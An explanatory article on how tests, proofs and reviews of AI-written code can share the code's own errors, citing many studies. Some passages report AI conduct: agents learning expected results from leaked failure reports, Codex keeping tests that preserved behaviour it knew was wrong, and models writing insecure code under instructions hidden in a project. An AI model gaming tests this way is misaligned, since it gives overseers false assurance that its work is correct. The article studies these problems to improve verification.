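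Hiding a scenario prevents the coding agent from copying it, but the agent and the model that judges the outcome can still make the same mistake. If both misread the carrier's price list in the same way, the judging model will accept $9 for a 20 kg parcel. A model that gets Okta's behavior wrong can also build the same error into both the program and the imitation of Okta. Scenarios may also become less secret with use, because an agent that keeps working until every scenario passes can learn from each failure. If the failure report contains the expected result, the agent can see what its code must produce, as it could with an ordinary test.

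Hidden tests can also leak through training data. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real issues mentioned earlier, scores agents with tests hidden from them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not clearly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2 had memorized from the project's release notes that the developers had added it. A company's private scenarios are much less exposed, as long as they stay private.

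### How agents' tests differ from people's

Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 pull requests involving agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of one. For changes of equal size in the same repository, agent involvement raised the odds of adding tests by 50 to 58 percent, depending on the kind of change. It lowered the odds of modifying existing tests by 24 to 30 percent and of deleting them by 23 to 49 percent. This matters because a developer who modifies or deletes a test has to know why it exists and whether anybody still wants the behaviour it checks.

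The tests that agents helped add were more likely to contain an oracle, but Milanese and colleagues did not check whether the expected values were right. In the 95 repositories they could build, they detected no difference in how well the two groups' tests covered the changed code. The comparison group is also a modest standard, since the median repository had three contributors and three stars (bookmarks from other users). Some of the group's pull requests may also have involved agents that left no trace.

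Agents' new tests often add little coverage. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents. Of those that changed code, 49.6 percent also changed tests. Among the merged requests that changed both and that the researchers could run, the agents' tests raised coverage of the changed lines in 23 of 64 Java requests and 136 of 605 Python requests. In many of the other Java requests, existing tests already ran every changed line, so coverage could not rise. This was rare in Python. About three quarters of the requests without a gain contained new tests, but those tests ran none of the changed lines that the existing tests had missed.

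Error-handling code had the lowest test coverage. Tests missed 81 percent of the new Python lines in this category and 86 percent of the Java lines, though there were only 43 such Java lines. Someone who has dealt with an outage may be more likely to test what happens when a service fails, but the study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

Agents also rely more on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. If the parcel program fetches its weight limit from the carrier's website, a test can replace the website with a mock that always returns 20 kg. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but the mock reflects what its author believes about the website. If the website reports the limit in pounds, and the model assumed kilograms in both the code and the mock, the test passes but the program fails in use. *Are Coding Agents Generating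 Over-Mocked Tests?* found that 36 percent of agents' test commits in 2025 added mocks, compared with 26 percent of other test commits. The gap was smaller in repositories with more agent activity, at 36 and 28 percent.

Results on other measures were mixed. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that 11.6 percent of the assertions in AI-written tests were ambiguous or could not be classified, compared with 1.5 percent in human-written tests. The AI-written tests were also more often flaky, meaning that they passed on some runs and failed on others without any change to the code. But they covered a wider variety of edge cases, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.32 for the human-written tests.

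### Why a higher mutation score does not settle independence

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favour of agents. They removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three coding agents write new ones. The table gives the mean mutation scores in percent. The figures for large projects are approximate because they were calculated from the other published averages.

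| Author of the tests | Small projects | Medium projects | Large projects | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86.3 | 81.7 | 75 | 81.8 |
| Cursor | 85.2 | 78.6 | 65 | 77.6 |
| Codex | 83.7 | 73.1 | 54 | 72.4 |
| People | 67.4 | 61.6 | 57 | 62.5 |

All three agents did better than people on average, though Codex had no advantage on large projects. Part of the lead comes from Cursor and Claude Code writing more tests. Their tests covered 3.7 and 2.2 lines of code each, compared with 8.5 for human-written tests. Codex wrote fewer but broader tests, which covered 11.6 lines each. People rarely have time to write tests for every line, so a tool that does this easily helps protect against later mistakes.

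But the agents wrote their tests with the finished code in front of them, and could run the tests and see the output. The researchers had also removed most of the documentation outside the code, to make the projects harder to recognise from training data. The agents therefore had to infer the intended behaviour mainly from the program. The scoring counted only tests that passed on that program, so an agent could score very well by recording what the code did, even where the code was wrong.

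In the parcel example, suite B got a higher mutation score than suite A because its tests require the faulty behavior. If an agent had written suite B and a person had written suite A, the agent would have looked like the better tester.

The comparison also doesn't count the faults that people's tests have already exposed. When a human-written test fails and a developer repairs the code, an agent later reads the repaired version. Some of the agent's expected values may therefore be correct only because of the tests that the researchers removed.

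Pasternak and colleagues also found direct signs of copying. They examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests, and in 75 of them (11.1 percent) it kept tests with faulty oracles. Some of these tests preserved behaviour that Codex had recognised as wrong. Others accepted whatever the program returned for malformed input. The analysis covered only Codex, and the researchers did not check the human-written tests for the same problem.

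A fair test of independence would have people and agents write tests from the same specification for programs with real, unrepaired faults. People might still do worse than the agents, but the result can't be predicted from the mutation scores.

### When the human tests are wrong

Human-written tests also contain mistakes, and few have received as much scrutiny as those in SWE-bench. Each task comes from an issue that an open-source project's developers resolved, and its tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

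Many flaws remained in the tasks. OpenAI's 2026 audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems with the tests or the description in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent), which means that at least 16 percent of the full set was flawed.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct programs over details that didn't matter. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the developers had created for their own fix and which wasn't mentioned in the issue, so any solution without a function of that name failed. The developers had carried details of one implementation into the tests, as models do when they see the code.

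In another 26 tasks, the tests required behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

Tests that are too weak cause less visible trouble, because nobody investigates a program that passes. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong repairs that had passed the SWE-bench tests. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to cope with missing values. The human-written test used data with values missing from both columns. One agent's repair removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the test but failed when only one column had a gap.

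Yu and colleagues found tests of this kind in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite. Of the agents' repairs that had passed those tasks, 92 of 584 were wrong in the first set and 170 of 599 in the second. (The often-quoted total of 345 wrong repairs includes others that had passed because the scoring software misread the test logs.)

The model GPT-4o wrote the additional tests that exposed these repairs. It supplied inputs that the developers had not thought of, and the developers' own repair served as the standard for correct behaviour. When an agent's repair behaved differently from the developers', two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

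## Reference programs, general properties and proofs

Differential testing uses an existing program as the standard, as Yu and colleagues did with the developers' repairs. A tester runs the new program and a trusted one, the reference, on the same inputs and investigates every input on which they differ. The tester therefore doesn't have to write an expected value for each input.

Suppose the carrier has an old billing program that has always charged the right price. A loop can run both programs at every whole weight from 1 to 40 kg. They agree at 39 weights, but at 20 kg the old program returns $5 and the new one $9. The expected prices come from the old program, so a model's misreading of the specification can't affect them. The tester has to trust whoever wrote the old program instead, and has to know that the rules haven't changed. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that an agent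 copied when it translated the old program into the new one.

### A C compiler checked against GCC

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes a project that relied on a reference program. In early 2026, sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which turns C source code into machine code. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000.

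At first, each agent could work on a different failing test. The Linux kernel, however, amounted to a single test, because all of its files have to work together. Every agent ran into the same fault, repaired it and overwrote the others' repairs. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler:

1. The test program compiles a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which is most of them, with GCC.
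2. If the kernel works, the new compiler has handled its files well enough.
3. If the kernel breaks, the test program recompiles some of those files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down where the fault is.

If one of 1,024 files is causing a failure, ten builds are enough to find it, because each build halves the number of files that could be responsible. Carlini also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

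Here GCC served mainly to locate faults. Two correct compilers can produce different machine code for the same file, so the test program checked whether the finished kernel worked. This check is an implicit oracle, and it could miss a slightly wrong calculation that doesn't cause a crash. Established test suites covered some of what this check could miss, and the new compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most of them. Carlini wrote that the check on the agents' work has to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

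A new program can also pass such a comparison by calling the reference. To start on ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler could only produce a version of more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this step. Carlini discloses this, but a tester who didn't know would be comparing GCC with itself for this step and would find no differences.

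Decompilation allows a stricter comparison. Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* describes reconstructing a game's source code so that it compiles to the same machine code as the original. Identical machine code behaves identically on every input, so the reconstruction also keeps any faults in the original game. Lewis often runs Claude and Codex in parallel because they tend to produce different answers, and a wrong answer only wastes time, since its machine code will not match.

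### Rules instead of results

Most new programs have no trusted equivalent to compare against, but a tester may still know a rule that every correct result must obey, even without knowing the results themselves. Property-based testing checks such a rule, called a property, on many generated inputs. The test's author writes the property and describes the valid inputs, and a tool such as the Python library Hypothesis generates inputs to look for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, it looks for a simpler input that also breaks the property.

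Here are three properties that someone might write for the parcel program.

| Property | On the faulty code | On the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| The price never falls as the weight rises | passes | passes |
| The price at the stated limit equals the lower price | fails | passes |
| Every parcel at or above the limit costs $9 | passes | fails |

The first property is correct, and a model that had misread the limit would probably still write it correctly. But it can't reveal the misreading, because both versions of the program satisfy it. The second property detects the fault, but a model can write it only by placing 20 kg in the cheap range, which is what the code's author got wrong. The third property generalizes the mistake in suite B. So a property helps against a shared misreading only if its author can get it right without relying on the words that the code's author misread.

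Checking general properties is easiest where a right answer is hard to produce but easy to check. A sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as before, and a tester can state this without knowing how to sort. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared writing programs with writing property checks on 100 contest problems. The model DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote correct programs for 63 percent of the problems and accurate checks for 87 percent. On the hardest third, the figures were 32.4 and 76.5 percent. Discarding checks that contradicted the problem's worked examples raised the checks' overall accuracy to 93 percent. Properties are much less useful for a business rule such as the parcel price, because producing the answer and checking it require the same fact.

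The generator also has to find an input that triggers the fault. Suppose the property is that every parcel up to and including 20 kg costs $5. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If it drew weights at random from 1 to 30 kg, it would include exactly 20 kg about 97 percent of the time using whole kilograms, but only about 0.3 percent of the time using whole grams. The test's author therefore has to tell it to try values around the limit.

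Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *PBT-Bench* that writing tests as properties shifts the errors from expected values to inputs. They put 365 faults into 40 Python libraries, choosing faults that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger, and gave agents the faulty code and its documentation. When told to write properties, the agents found 42 to 83 percent of the faults, depending on the model.

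Jing and colleagues also examined samples of failed attempts. When agents wrote ordinary tests, 59 percent of the failures came from wrong expected values and 32 percent from using a few inputs that missed the fault. When agents wrote properties, 31 percent came from generators with the wrong range of values and another 31 percent from filters that excluded the inputs that would have triggered the fault. In the parcel example, such a filter would skip 20 kg.

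Asking for properties did not help every model, and some of the gains had another cause. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gain, going from finding 39 percent of the faults to 81 percent. Under the more open-ended instructions, it had stopped after finding one fault per problem, while the property instructions told it to cover the whole documentation.

### Bugs and false alarms in real software

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 write properties for 100 popular Python packages. The agent read each module's code and documentation, tested the properties it found there and reported 984 suspected bugs. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the more highly ranked reports and judged 56 percent to be valid, though the two reviewers often disagreed before discussing them. Of the 21 reports that a model ranked highest, 18 were valid.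 One of these showed that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution with only positive values, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

Another report shows how a reasonable property can be wrong. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, and found that a date library returned other weekdays for some years in the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the library combines two calendar systems. A later account, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, concludes that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

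In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten larger programs, including compilers and databases. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest awaited an answer. Only 24 of the 180 reports described crashes, hangs or similar errors. The others described wrong results, which a test can detect only by checking them against some criterion for correctness.

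Only 3 in 180 were rejected, but this rate understates how often false alarms occur because it was measured after heavy filtering. A model discarded the failures it classified as false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, only 9 were real bugs. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent.

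Some of these tests used one part of a program as a reference for another. The database PostgreSQL has a function that returns the nth value in a group of rows and another that lists all the values. The agent called both in the same query and checked that the nth item in the list equaled the single value. In one case the list began with a value, but the first function returned nothing. A mismatch like this shows that at least one function is wrong, but not which one. The test would also miss a fault in any code that both functions use.

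In another case, the agent wrote the reference program itself. It turned the manual for cronie, which runs jobs at scheduled times, into a 92-line Python program and compared that program's schedules with cronie's. A setting that means every second day, counting from Sunday, should never select a Monday, but cronie's tool listed one. If the agent had also written cronie, it could have misread the manual the same way both times, and the schedules would have matched.

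Both studies tested established software, so neither measured whether a model's properties expose that model's own misreadings. Naziri and colleagues found that 78 percent of the properties were stated in documentation and 14 percent in code. For programs that run language models, 38 percent were stated in code. A property taken from the code can carry the code's fault into the test, as a copied expected value can.

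### What a proof covers

A property-based test tries some of the valid inputs, whereas a formal proof covers all of them. Someone first writes the specification in logic, in two parts. The precondition states which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition states what must then be true of the result. A tool called a verifier tries to prove that whenever an input satisfies the precondition, the program's result satisfies the postcondition. The usual notation is

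{P} C {Q},

where P is the precondition, C the code and Q the postcondition.

For the parcel program, let P be that the weight is above zero, and Q that the price is $5 if the weight is at most 20 kg and $9 otherwise. The faulty code breaks this rule at 20 kg, so no proof exists, whether or not anyone thinks to test that weight.

Suppose the model that wrote the faulty code also writes the specification and misreads the limit again. Its postcondition is that the price is $5 if the weight is below 20 kg and $9 otherwise. The faulty code satisfies this at every weight, so the verifier accepts it. The verifier would reject the corrected code. The proof is valid, but it establishes only that the code and the specification agree, so a misreading they share goes undetected.

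A specification can also be correct but too weak. For example, both versions of the program satisfy the postcondition that the price is either $5 or $9. A precondition that excludes parcels of exactly 20 kg also allows both versions to be proved correct, because they agree at all the remaining weights. A proof removes the need to choose test inputs, but it still requires trust in the author of the specification.

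### How often model-written specifications are wrong

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this directly on 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave three models each program and its written requirement, without telling them that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make the proof fail, since the program does not meet its requirement.

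| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Judged faithful | Proved, having followed the faulty code | Proved, being too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 36 | 33 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers classified the specifications using test cases and could not classify 303 of those GPT-5.5 wrote.

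The last two columns matter most for shared errors. In 185 cases the verifier proved a faulty program correct, and in 111 of these the specification repeated the code's mistake. Those 111 cases are the formal counterpart of suite B. False assurance was more likely for programs with branches but no loops, like the parcel program. For these, the verifier accepted the faulty code in 67 of 363 attempts, or 18 percent.

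Proofs of correct programs were also uncommon. With the same information, the models produced a specification that the verifier could prove in 277 of 1,500 attempts on correct programs. If 20 percent of all programs are wrong, as in the earlier examples, these rates imply that about 8.5 percent of proved programs are wrong. A proof is then useful evidence that a program is correct, but far from conclusive. A failed proof is weak evidence of a fault, because most attempts to prove correct programs also failed.

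Tools that aim for successful proofs may make models more likely to copy the code into the specification. On correct programs, the verifier proved 22.7 percent of specifications from models that saw only the code, 18.5 percent when they also saw the requirement, and 9.3 percent when they saw the requirement but not the body of the code. One task asked for the number of cells in a shape that grows by adding all neighbouring cells. Given the requirement and the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that followed this definition, and the verifier could not complete the proof. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the proof succeeded at once, but it established only that the program computes its own formula.

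*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 Rust programs that had already been proved against specifications from five models, most of them fairly old. Only 42.3 percent of the specifications passed three further checks: that they were not vacuous, that they gave the right verdict on known inputs and outputs, and that they were logically equivalent to a reference specification. The rest were not necessarily all wrong, because failing to prove equivalence does not establish a difference. The firmer result is that 23.6 percent failed at least one known case.

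One specification was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. If the collection contains the lists [1, 2] and [3], the specification would accept [9]. The code was correct, so the proof succeeded, but a program that returned [9] could also pass.

The reference specifications had problems too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues selected 61 of the 762 for review and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 model-written specifications that had disagreed with it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version, so in those 10 cases the error had been in the reference.

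Specifications that are empty or contradict themselves would let almost anything pass, but they seem to be uncommon. *Re:Form* (2025) classified 115 failures in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and found 60 weak specifications, 51 that could not be proved and only 4 trivial ones. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) also found few logical contradictions. A weak specification is harder to spot than an empty or contradictory one because each of its statements is true.

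Ordinary tests can help find these gaps. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), two models together added specifications and proof hints to 110 Dafny programs, and 98.2 percent passed. Test cases exposed weak postconditions even where the verifier had accepted the code. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write stronger specifications by rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs. In the parcel example, a specification should reject a price of $9 at 20 kg. But somebody has to supply that case and know that $9 is wrong, so both methods still need a reliable source of expected results.

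### What lies outside the proof

Ten agents wrote and verified a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. According to the Lean project (2026), it also passed the test suite. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data below a certain size and then decompressing it gives back the original data. This rules out many faults, but the theorem would also hold if compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged, or both used the same wrong file format. Tests against files from other programs therefore remain necessary.

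*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a Claude agent attacked a partly verified Lean program with 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, which is impressive for software of this kind, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs and could be crashed by a 156-byte file that vastly overstated the size of its contents. The other was in the runtime, the underlying software that every Lean program uses and that the proofs assume to be correct.

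The proof checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made it mark a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. Several groups have written independent versions of Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. Running a proof through more than one guards against a fault in a single kernel, provided the others don't share it. None of them checks whether the specification is right, so they would all accept a valid proof that a 20 kg parcel costs $9 if the specification required it.

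## Separate review of code and tests

Passing tests show that the code and the tests agree. A reviewer who reads both against the specification can also check whether the expected values are right and which cases are untested. In the parcel example, a reviewer who compares the suites with the words "20 kg or less" can find two problems that running them doesn't reveal: suite B's 20 kg test should expect $5, and suite A has no test at the limit.

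But a review produces only an opinion, and a reviewer can misread "20 kg or less" as the author did or approve a wrong value because it looks right. The risk presumably depends on how much the reviewer shares with the author. The reviewer can be the same model in the same session, the same model in a fresh context, another model or a person. Most of the experiments below had reviewers judge code, so they only indirectly indicate how often a reviewer would question an expected value in a test.

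### The same session

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate work more leniently when it comes from their own side of a conversation. They had ten models rate the same work in different positions. In the baseline, the work arrived in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply before the user asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the work and its rating in a single reply.

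All ten models showed the bias in at least one task, though not in every task. In one task, models wrote patches for real issues from SWE-bench and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The official tests determined which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues summarised the ratings with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

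The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. This means the model ranked a failing patch above a working one about 1, 8 and 11 times in 100, respectively. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing patches. In a related task, the models had written insecure code because of malicious instructions hidden in the project. In one set-up, self-attribution made a model five times more likely to approve the insecure patch.

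In the coding tasks, the bias was strong only when the work was the model's own and also appeared in its own part of the conversation. Being told who wrote the patch does not explain the bias, since telling a model that it or another model had written the patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. When the researchers put another model's patch in the reviewer's previous turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer can avoid the bias by pasting the work into a new conversation. Allowing the model more reasoning had no consistent effect.

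A developer may also miss the problem, because people usually evaluate a reviewer on a fixed set of patches from elsewhere, and the same-session reviewer looks nearly perfect on those.

The 0.99 is probably higher than everyday review would achieve. The models wrote each patch in one attempt without running anything, and the researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so some of the failing patches may have been easy to spot.

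### The same model in a fresh context

A fresh context would not be enough for independent review if models could recognise their own code and favoured it. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) found little sign that they can. Five models were shown one solution at a time and asked whether they had written it. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on a model's own code and on other code, was between 49 and 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When asked to pick their own code from two solutions, most models tended to pick the longer one.

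Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clear self-preference. It judged its own solution better than DeepSeek-V3's in 75 percent of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Haiku's solution in only 63 percent of the same pairs. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type hints from all the code and gave local variables neutral names. With these changes, Haiku chose its own solution in 48 percent of pairs and Gemini chose it in 49 percent. Haiku apparently favored well-documented code, including its own.

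*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) examines whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. Four models wrote texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters. When a draft broke a rule, a checking program confirmed that a small edit would fix it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a model from another family did the same in a new one.

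Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3 percent of the good edits, and other models rejected 20.4 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 12.9 percentage points fewer rejections by the drafts' writers to 2.7 points more, so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts. The comparison is rather imprecise, because the other models' rejection rate ranged from 9 to 44 percent depending on whose drafts they judged.

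This seems to conflict with the fall from 0.99 to 0.89, since the models in both experiments judged their own work in the conversation where they wrote it. But Guey and Bougault's models saw a specific edit that already pointed to the flaw and only had to agree that it helped, while Khullar and colleagues' models had to find whatever was wrong with a whole patch. A bias that makes a model search less carefully would affect only the second task. If the bias is of this kind, a specific objection, such as "the price list says $5 at 20 kg", might work even in the original session, where a request to check the tests would not.

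Self-preference is clearer in tasks without a right answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat, which favoured itself most, picked its own answer in both orders of presentation 74 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19 percent of the time, against a baseline of 42 percent. Three of the 100 questions involved writing code, so these results are weak evidence about code review, where a specification and a test run limit how much a reviewer's taste can affect the verdict.

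### Ten models review one another's code

A model that does not recognise its own code may still read the request the same way each time. The best evidence on this comes from a review experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, in which ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations of requests from real Python projects. Each model had written 109 of the wrong implementations, all submitted as finished, and a correct one for each of the same requests. The reviewers worked in fresh containers, did not know which model had written the code, and could write and run tests. The table shows four of the ten models.

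| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

None of the ten reviewers both rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in more than 19 percent of pairs, and overall 53 percent of their verdicts were right. Suppose again that 200 programs in 1,000 are wrong. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, would approve 154 of the wrong programs and 738 of the 800 correct ones, so 17.3 percent of the approved programs would be wrong, compared with 20 percent before the review. GPT-6 Astra would lower the share only to 19.5 percent and would reject 467 of the correct programs.

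The three GPT models were much more lenient with their own code. Each accepted between 68 and 82 percent of its own wrong implementations, but only 37 to 52 percent of other authors'. They also rejected less of their own correct code, 14 to 34 percent compared with 45 to 61 percent of other authors'. Opus 5.5 showed a smaller gap, accepting 91 percent of its own wrong code and 75 percent of other authors'. Most of the other models accepted nearly everything, so their rates could not differ much between their own code and other authors'.

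Every review took place in a new session, so nothing in the conversation could have caused this. A shared reading of the request would explain it well. A model that fills a gap in the request one way when it writes code is likely to fill it the same way when it reviews. Its own code then matches its reading, whether or not the code is correct, and code that fills the gap differently looks wrong. The model could also favor code in a familiar style, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Still, the result is more direct evidence of shared misreading than the cross-testing experiments provided.

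The GPT reviewers caught more faults in the other authors' code mainly because they rejected more code overall, including about half of the correct code. Their results therefore don't show that a GPT model's code needs a reviewer from another company.

### Whether a second model helps

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared three of the four kinds of reviewer on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each of the 30. The table gives average results per review. F1 combines the two preceding columns into one score that is high only if both are high.

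| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0 |

No other reviewer's F1 score in the table differs significantly from that of Opus in a new session. The new session also lacked the original request, so the conversation is not the only difference between the first two rows. The third column overstates false alarms because it includes genuine errors that reviewers found but nobody had planted.

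Combining reviewers had a clearer effect. One Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7 percent of the errors, against 42.7 percent for two Opus reviews in separate new sessions. The gain may come largely from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models, since two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82. Opus's three runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and both percentages above include its best run.

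Song's method also can't show whether a second model avoids the first model's misreadings, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer and hasn't misunderstood anything. And an automatic matcher decided which errors a reviewer had found, partly by comparing Korean keywords, although 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the best run were in English.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review on mistakes that models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for the same 116 contest problems, and each model then reviewed both sets of programs. The reviewer received the problem and the draft program, could not run any code, and returned a final program.

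| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Programs repaired | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

A matrix like this can separate a writer's blind spots from a reviewer's ability. After review, the same-model rows average 87.9 percent solved and the cross-model rows 86.2 percent. Having a different model review the code therefore brought no benefit on average, and the better model was the better reviewer of both sets of drafts. GPT-5.5 also repaired 21 of its own programs in a fresh context, which means many of its mistakes were slips it could catch on a second look.

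False alarms can break correct programs here because the reviewer rewrites the code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's mostly correct drafts, it broke four times as many programs as it repaired. A developer with access to both models would have done best to use Opus without a review, which solved 106 problems at about $0.23 each. Having Opus review GPT-5.5's drafts solved 104 at about $0.44 each. Contest problems are stated precisely, though, and review may help more when the request is vague.

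Otterson's comparison of critics from two providers in mutation testing had a similar problem, because differences in ability and output limits could explain the gap. Different models' errors overlap so much that accuracy as a reviewer is probably a better reason to choose a model than who made it.

### How many real faults AI reviewers find

Most code-review tools write a list of comments rather than a verdict on the whole program, and a person decides which comments matter. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how often such lists include a known bug. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were reported afterwards. The reviewing agents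 were not told that the pull requests contained bugs.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug among its first five comments in 71.9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7 percent. Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone caught 50 percent of the bugs and that humans and the agent together would catch 82.1 percent. The researchers built the benchmark with equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, so the 50 percent does not measure how good human reviewers are. The agent's detection rate on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, 64.2 percent, is more informative.

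Opus 5 wrote about six comments per pull request, and the benchmark records only whether one of them matched the known bug, so the number of false alarms among the others is unknown. This scoring method probably explains much of the contrast with the poor verdicts in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, because a reviewer can often list the real problem among several suspicions without being able to tell which one is right.

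The agents' odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of the project, other files or a test run. The agents did up to 25.5 percent worse on two very large proprietary codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in the changes. Some agents also accepted misleading comments or pull request descriptions. In the parcel program, a reviewer can spot a wrong price limit only with the price list. If the pull request describes the limit as "under 20 kg", an agent that relies on the description will approve both the code and suite B.

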